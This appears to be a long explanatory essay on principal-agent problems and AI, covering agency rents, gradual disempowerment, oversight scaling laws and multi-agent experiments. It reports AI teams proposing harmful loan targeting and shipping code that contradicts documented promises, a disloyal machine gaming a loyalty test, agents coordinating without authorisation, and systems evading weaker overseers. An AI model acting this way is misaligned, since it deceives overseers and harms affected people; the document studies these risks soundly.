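When an agent becomes more capable, the effect is much the same as adding departments, because his work takes longer to understand and the principal has no more hours than before. She can keep all her formal authority and still lose some control, even in a model where nobody breaks a rule. She may not mind if the agent wants what she wants.

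### Do losses explode as agents get smarter?

People who study AI disagree about whether this record is reassuring about agents far more capable than any person. In 2019 Paul Christiano predicted that machines would improve faster at goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate, than at goals that are hard to measure, such as helping that person work out whether they should. He also predicted that some systems would end up seeking influence, and that people would gradually lose the ability to steer society.

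The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that research on principals and agents gives no sign of such a disaster. He expects losses to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If a fifth of the value is lost and a better agent doubles the total from 100 to 200, the principal receives 160 instead of 80. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when agents can hide more, results are noisier, agents are harder to replace or agents can coordinate more easily. They have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, and doubts that the child would be safer with stupid ones. He thinks anyone who claims that AI is different has to show why.

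This argument depends heavily on "all else equal." A much smarter agent would probably be better at hiding things, harder to replace and better at coordinating with others, and all three are on Hanson's own list. He also points out that economists' models usually assume agents who reason perfectly, and that the losses in those models are still modest. But a model in which every agent already reasons perfectly can't show what happens as agents get better at reasoning.

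Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in 2020 and asked Christiano whether he expected unusually large losses. He didn't, but he was worried about what agents would do with ordinary agency rents, the gains an agent makes beyond the pay needed to get the work done.

Suppose all wealth grows by 5% a year, and each year 1% of what people own passes to their artificial agents, who save all of it. After 69 years people own about 14 times as much as they started with, which fits Hanson's prediction, but they own only half of all wealth and their share keeps falling. If an employee saves the money she made by shirking, buys a gun with it and shoots her employer, the economists' measure counts only the shirking.

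Rents don't have to accumulate like this. The estate agent's clients lost thousands of dollars, but she kept almost none of it. Carlier and Davidson first wrote that agents would inevitably earn some rents, but withdrew the claim when a reader pointed out that competition could remove them. Software is easy to copy, so competition among AI agents could be fierce. But rents tend to rise when tasks are complex and hard to monitor. Christiano and Hanson agree that without rents AI agents would not get rich, because their owners would keep the money.

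### Ministers who deposed their kings

Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, discusses Hanson's example of a young monarch in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. Edward V of England was twelve when Richard III, his official protector, deposed him in 1483 and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lasted 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong argues that economists find modest losses because they study places where courts and rivals punish serious betrayal. If nobody could punish a powerful AI, most of their findings would not apply to it.

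A commenter objects that Armstrong chose cases where things went wrong. Ministers also deposed many adult rulers, and if they did so just as often, the child's ignorance made no difference. Nobody in the exchange had figures comparing the two. Armstrong's examples do show that an agent can take everything, which economic models rarely include, but they are poor evidence that he does so because he is cleverer. Richard, for example, depended more on soldiers and allies than on being better educated than his nephew.

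Carlier and Davidson doubt that enforcement is the main problem. They argue that people who found they couldn't enforce agreements with AI systems would stop using them, so enforcement probably works wherever people use them. This seems too optimistic about timing, because a principal may discover that she has lost control only after she has come to depend on the agent. Similarly, the Chinese government could not undo the effects of the false harvest reports of 1958 once it had taken the grain.

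### What the models leave out

Carlier and Davidson's more damaging finding was that economists have rarely studied this situation. They searched the literature, consulted several contract theorists and found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. When economists give the two sides different abilities, the principal is usually the smarter one, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes.

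Nearly all the models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, as the landowner did when she capped the height of her wall. Carlier and Davidson mention an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to stop the oceans becoming more acidic. It finds a chemical reaction that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. A model that gives the principal a full list of possible actions rules out such accidents by assumption, so it can't provide evidence that they are unlikely.

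A few economists have modelled principals who don't know all the options. In one model, an employer doesn't realise that a worker can improve this year's results at the expense of later ones. The worker does so and the employer loses. Carlier and Davidson thought the result followed too directly from the assumptions to be very informative, and doubted that more models of this kind would help.

Hanson disagreed. He argued that ordinary principals overlook things all the time, so if the standard models failed to explain real agency problems for this reason, economists would have had a strong incentive to build better ones. In his view, those who think unawareness matters so much for AI should either explain why AI is different or build the models themselves. He added that simple models, such as supply and demand, can be useful even when their conclusions are obvious.

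He is right that obviousness is no objection. But his reply doesn't restore his original argument, which relied on what economists had found. If almost nobody has modelled a principal less capable than her agent, the absence of disasters in the literature is weak evidence either way about whether they will happen.

### Help from outside the contract

Besides her own knowledge, a principal has the protection of law and custom, which fill gaps in her contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns points only for moving boxes, and so knocks over a vase in its path. A human worker on the same terms would walk around the vase. If she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or have trouble finding another, and she would probably feel ashamed.

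No fixed rule about vases could replace her judgment. She might reasonably break a vase if the boxes held urgent medical supplies, but perhaps not if the patients believed the vase was sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think writing all of a community's norms into a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. A machine would have to learn to predict which actions the people around it would condemn, and count that condemnation against those actions.

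This explains a good deal about the estate agents and obstetricians. They can lose their licences, and their training taught them what their profession considers disgraceful. A patient who can't tell whether she needed surgery can sue, and her lawyer can ask another obstetrician, who knows about as much as the one she is suing.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest that an agent's behaviour could reveal its loyalty. Human intervention is worse for a disloyal machine than for a loyal one, because it changes more of what the disloyal machine would have done. A machine that willingly asks for human input may therefore be more trustworthy. This test gets weaker as machines become more capable, since a disloyal machine that understood the test could ask for input on minor matters to earn trust on major ones.

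### Experiments with weaker overseers

AI models let researchers vary the gap in capability directly. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had pairs of models debate questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without help. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, presumably because true answers are easier to argue for. However, a program checked the debaters' quotations against the story, which limited how much they could invent. The debaters' advantage over the judges was also access to the story rather than greater intelligence.

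*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, estimated how often oversight succeeds when a system is more capable than its overseer. The study used games that pit an overseer against a system trying to get past it, and measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below her opponent can expect about 9% of the points. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight would succeed an estimated 52% of the time in a debate, but only 9 to 14% of the time in the other three games, which included finding deliberately hidden flaws in computer code. All these rates fell further for even stronger systems.

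These results are the clearest signs in this research that control weakens as the capability gap grows, and that how quickly it weakens depends heavily on the task. They are also close to a worst case, because the stronger player does everything it can to beat the overseer, whereas the landowner's engineer only wanted a wall 10 centimetres too high.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that AI systems which delegate work to one another already face the principal-agent problem from economics. A supervising model doesn't see everything its subordinate has read, can't interpret its internal calculations, and may get an explanation written afterwards instead of the actual reasoning. They recommend the usual remedies, including closer monitoring, better screening and rewards tied to results, all of which still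 require a supervisor who can recognise a good result.

### How far the evidence stretches

The studies of houses and births support Hanson within limits. A client who knows much less than her agent can expect to lose only a few percent, and a better agent will usually leave her better off. There is no obvious reason this would change if all obstetricians became twice as skilled, as long as they could still testify against one another.

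The same figures should not be extended to an agent that is more capable than everyone who might check it. In both studies, the client had to approve a familiar kind of decision, other experts could judge the work, and the agent could not use the gains to escape supervision. Large institutions meet these conditions only in part. DuPont knew things about its chemical that no regulator did, and its neighbours lost far more than 3.7%. But rival companies employed equally good chemists, and the documents eventually came out in court.

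The danger seems to depend less on the gap in capability between principal and agent than on whether someone else is nearly as capable as the agent and willing to help the principal. A company that knows more than its shareholders can have competent auditors, and a ministry that knows more than voters can face competent judges. If an agent became much more capable than these people too, or if they came to depend on it, past agency losses would be a poor guide to how much it might harm its principal.

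## What happens to control when machines replace the people inside institutions?

The people who do an institution's ordinary work can help a principal check an agent, as auditors, judges and rival experts can. A company needs staff and customers, and a government needs officials, soldiers and taxpayers. Any of them can refuse, leave or talk to a journalist, so the people in charge have to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. If machines could do the work instead, this check would weaken even if no laws changed.

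### Control through dependence

Even rulers who ignore public opinion have had to give way to people they needed. Charles I governed England for eleven years without a parliament, then called one in 1640 because he needed money to fight the Scots. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup soon collapsed.

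People who might report an illegal plan protect the public, but this protection weakens when a plan needs fewer people. Suppose a plan needs 100 people, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that they all stay silent is 13%. If machines replace 80 of them, that chance rises to 67%, and if only five people remain, it is 90%. A company could therefore keep some people in every process and still remove most of this protection.

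Workers can refuse to cooperate without holding a vote, even in dictatorships. But this power belongs to the people who do the work, who may not be the people the institution answers to. OpenAI's employees used it to defeat a board that had a duty to benefit humanity, and Frederick the Great's officials used it to preserve serfdom. Leaders who replace their staff with obedient machines would get rid of corruption and sabotage as well as principled refusals.

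### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions without any rebellion by machines or sudden jump in what AI can do. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People steer these systems openly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also steer them silently, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. It is easy to overlook the silent influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.
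3. If AI takes over the work, people will lose the silent influence, and their votes and purchases will count for less too.
4. Where institutions already gain from harming people, AI will help them do so more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against limits on AI.
6. If all these systems drift away from what people want, humanity could permanently lose the power to influence its future, and perhaps even the means to survive.

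Kulveit and colleagues report that labour has received about 60% of the income in American GDP for over a century, while consumers account for about 70% of the spending. The two shares are connected because most people live on their wages. Companies make what ordinary people want largely because those people have wages to spend.

Suppose the poorest 90% of households earn two thirds of all wages and own a tenth of the capital. When wages make up 60% of national income, these households receive 44% of it. If AI cuts the wage share to 15%, they receive 18.5%. They would still be richer than before if the economy tripled, but businesses would have much less reason to cater to them. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

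Wages might give little warning of either. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. Anyone looking only at pay would think for years that workers were gaining.

States depend on people too. They have educated their populations and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. A government that drew its taxes from AI companies would have less reason to do either. If it also used machines as police, there would be no officers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and better surveillance might let it stop protests before they started. Cultural movements also depend on people. A movement that ruins its followers eventually runs out of them, but AI systems could keep it going without them.

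People might find it hard to stop this replacement even if they saw it coming. A company that made humans approve every decision could lose business to one that didn't. Employers must obey minimum-wage and safety laws for people but not for software, and they have little reason to train people for jobs they expect to automate. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, add that tasks that still need humans could become economic bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them. The last human check in a process may also be its slowest step, so competition will put the most pressure on firms to remove it.

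### Do states neglect people they don't need?

Rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar income and need little tax from their citizens, are the nearest thing to a test. Kulveit and colleagues see them as evidence that a government becomes less responsive when it depends less on its people. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, makes the same comparison, but it wrongly describes most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman, along with those of Venezuela, as living in abject poverty. Saudi citizens have a fairly comfortable life but no elected national parliament, which fits relative disempowerment better than destitution.

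Political scientists disagree about whether oil wealth weakens democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that rising oil income did not generally make them less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen answered in 2014 that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took control of oil revenue from foreign companies. Norway had been a democracy for decades before it found oil, and it remained one. Oil money probably does more to help rulers who already face weak checks than to destroy checks that are strong.

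Pensioners are harder for Kulveit and colleagues to explain. Rich countries hardly need their labour, yet pensioners have considerable political power because they vote. This suggests that people can keep the influence they have through voting even when their work is no longer needed. But workers love pensioners and expect to grow old themselves, and no state has yet been able to do without almost everyone's labour.

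*Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that language models process. It urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens, and Norway's experience gives some support for acting early. But the tax would make governments depend more on AI for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who depend on the state for their income lose leverage over it, while the state gains leverage over them. The tax might then protect people's incomes but not their influence.

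### How far has replacement gone?

AI can already do some work that recently needed teams of skilled people. Genewein and colleagues mention one project that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and another that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. These examples show what AI can do, but not how many people an institution can do without.

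In late 2025, roughly 18% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI in some part of their business, and the share was rising. A firm whose accountant asks a chatbot about spreadsheets can count as a user even if it has replaced nobody.

AI companies have gone much further. In an August 2025 survey by Anthropic, 132 of its engineers and researchers estimated that they used its Claude models in about 60% of their work. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. These self-reported estimates describe older models and come from the company that sells them, so they are only a rough guide to what its staff do now.

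A company in which AI does 60% of the work may still depend completely on its staff if it can't finish anything without the 40% that people do. The few people who can do that part might gain bargaining power for a while. The company's dependence on them could therefore last through years of heavy automation, then disappear quickly once machines can do the remaining tasks.

### Would people keep their power anyway?

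People would still have their legal rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, argues that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Shareholders could still elect directors. If AI made a few companies enormously rich, other citizens could vote to tax them, even if nobody needed those citizens' labour.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that ordinary citizens could lose influence, but questions whether everyone would. If AI systems do what the people in charge of them want, it is hard to see how the leaders of powerful states and AI companies would lose control. On this view, the danger is that a few owners, executives and officials will end up with most of the power.

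AI could also improve oversight. A voter with a good AI adviser could find out what a thousand-page budget meant for her town, and a small shareholder could check far more of a company's accounts than any auditor does today. Some critics expect such advisers to detect when a company has stopped serving anybody, early enough for courts or owners to step in.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership is enough to keep people in control. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. They also expect AI to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise closely, so any review would rely on more AI. A minister might sign every law but rely on a machine to draft it, explain it and predict its effects. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she would have formal authority,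 but the machine would have most of the real authority.

Another reply is that most AI systems will work for companies and government agencies rather than individuals. A system could follow a company's instructions perfectly while the company served nobody very well. The critics answer that boards and shareholders would notice, but how reassuring that is depends on how well they have noticed such failures in the past.

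The critics seem right that there is a stronger case that a few people will end up with power than that everyone will lose it. But a country that a few hundred people ran with machines would still fail all three tests of collective control, since nobody else could change its aims, reverse its decisions or stop it. The argument from legal rights also assumes that rulers will respect those rights when they no longer need the people who hold them. Courts and constitutions may be strong enough to ensure this, but until now rulers' dependence on those people has always helped protect their rights.

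### Do well-behaved agents make a well-behaved team?

If machines are to supervise other machines, it matters whether agents that behave well alone also behave well together. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to single AI agents and to teams of agents built on the same model. They tried five models, and their main experiments used Claude models from Anthropic, where most of the researchers work.

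In ten of the tasks, the AI acted as a consultancy advising a client on a plan that could make money by harming people. The researchers based each task on a real case that an American regulator had brought against a company or individual. One client was a bank that wanted more profit from loans to poorer households that kept refinancing. Other AI models graded the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and for how well they followed ethical principles adapted from Anthropic's published rules for Claude.

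The other two tasks involved writing software. One program had to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, and the other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs down.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. On the consultancy tasks, single agents scored an average of 2.92 points higher on ethics. They also refused more often, and refusals received close to full marks, but the gap was still 2.27 points without them. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them also found the teams' less ethical.

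A single agent refused to exploit the bank's customers and suggested fairer loans, which earned it 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team of agents proposed to target areas where households earned less than $45,000 a year and to keep paperwork that would help the bank defend itself against regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

Shen and colleagues found two main causes. When a manager split up a task, agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections rarely considered the ethics of the whole plan. Agents who did object often had no effect because the others stopped emailing them and carried on. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it was compatible with their own.

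In one run of the news task, a team promised in its documentation to minimise misinformation, but its code ranked misleading articles higher. Misinformation made up 88% of its top 50 articles, compared with 20% for the single agent in the matching run. The team's articles also got about 4.1 million views, while the single agent's got 2.7 million.

The excluded agents had even less power than a human employee who objects. They could refuse to help, but the team didn't need them, and they had no regulator or newspaper to go to. An institution made of such agents could do something even if many of them objected to it.

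These results depend heavily on the model. The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores fell below the single agents', on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten consultancy tasks | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The newer model nearly closed the ethics gap on the consultancy and sepsis tasks but not on the news task. Where the gap nearly closed, its teams also lost most of their business advantage, which fell from 0.55 to 0.06 in the consultancy. This is as expected if the most profitable plans are also the harmful ones.

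Claude Sonnet 4 also showed large gaps, but OpenAI's models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send emails in the right format. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so the results may not hold for later models.

The researchers designed the tasks to set profit against ethics, so the results don't show how often AI teams misbehave in ordinary work. The experiment also had no human teams for comparison. Human organisations can fail in similar ways. One of the cases behind the consultancy tasks was Countrywide, an American mortgage lender that paid $335 million to settle claims that it had charged minority borrowers more. The results are a good reason to test teams separately from their members, but they don't establish that machines run companies worse than people do.

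### Can roles and courts govern machines?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) suggest governing AI agents roughly as societies govern people. Developers now train models largely by having people judge their answers, which Evans and colleagues compare to a parent correcting a child. They doubt this method can work for billions of agents. Societies rely on institutions with clear roles rather than on everyone being virtuous. A court, for example, can function whoever the judge is, as long as the judge, lawyers and jury do what their roles require.

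Evans and colleagues propose "institutional alignment", in which branches of government and private companies would check one another, with humans and AI agents sharing the roles. A labour department's AI might check whether a company's hiring system discriminates, and a court's AI might examine a government agency's risk assessments. Without such systems, they argue, financial regulators would be trying to catch collusion among trading machines with spreadsheets.

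The proposal would help with the main weakness of oversight by less capable people, since an AI auditor could be nearly as capable as the system it audits. But Evans and colleagues support it only with an argument and some historical parallels, and do not test it. The experiment by Shen and colleagues shows that assigning roles can fail on its own. Its teams had managers, specialists and reviewers, but adding simple reviews did not close the ethics gap, and changing a team's structure made little difference.

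However, all the agents in those teams worked towards one goal, and nobody had the job of stopping the plan. Evans and colleagues want the checks to come from separate institutions with different aims, which the experiment did not test. Han's experiments with AI models are more encouraging, because accuracy rose when inspectors could verify reports and reject false ones.

Besides its roles, a court depends on a judge who works for neither side, a way for the losing party to appeal, and lawyers who can lose their careers for lying. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that such arrangements may not carry over to agents that people can copy, replace or reconfigure. An agent with no lasting identity has no reputation to lose. If the judge and both lawyers are copies of one model, they may also make the same mistake, as Kohli's panel of AI judges often did.

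Törnberg therefore wants to hold an identifiable person or organisation responsible for each agent. He would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and record each reviewer's judgment before it sees the others'. He also wants independent appeals. Human authorities would set the agents' aims and decide which risks were acceptable.

Törnberg treats these rules as guesses until somebody tests them. Researchers could give identical populations of agents different rules and compare the results, which nobody can do with countries. He recommends measuring what the agents achieve separately from whether they stay within their instructions, because a rule might improve one and damage the other. He has a stake in the idea because he built MoltJournal, a journal for AI researchers, on some of these principles, but the case for testing does not depend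 on the journal.

Formal rules may also miss what agents work out among themselves. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents at OpenAI had coordinated without authorisation. Törnberg uses the incident to show that agents can develop conventions nobody planned.

Even good rules for AI agents would not replace the control people have when institutions depend on them. AI auditors might catch more fraud than human whistleblowers do, and AI judges might apply the law more consistently than people. But a government that wanted to escape their oversight could try to switch them off or change their instructions, without having to persuade thousands of people to go along.
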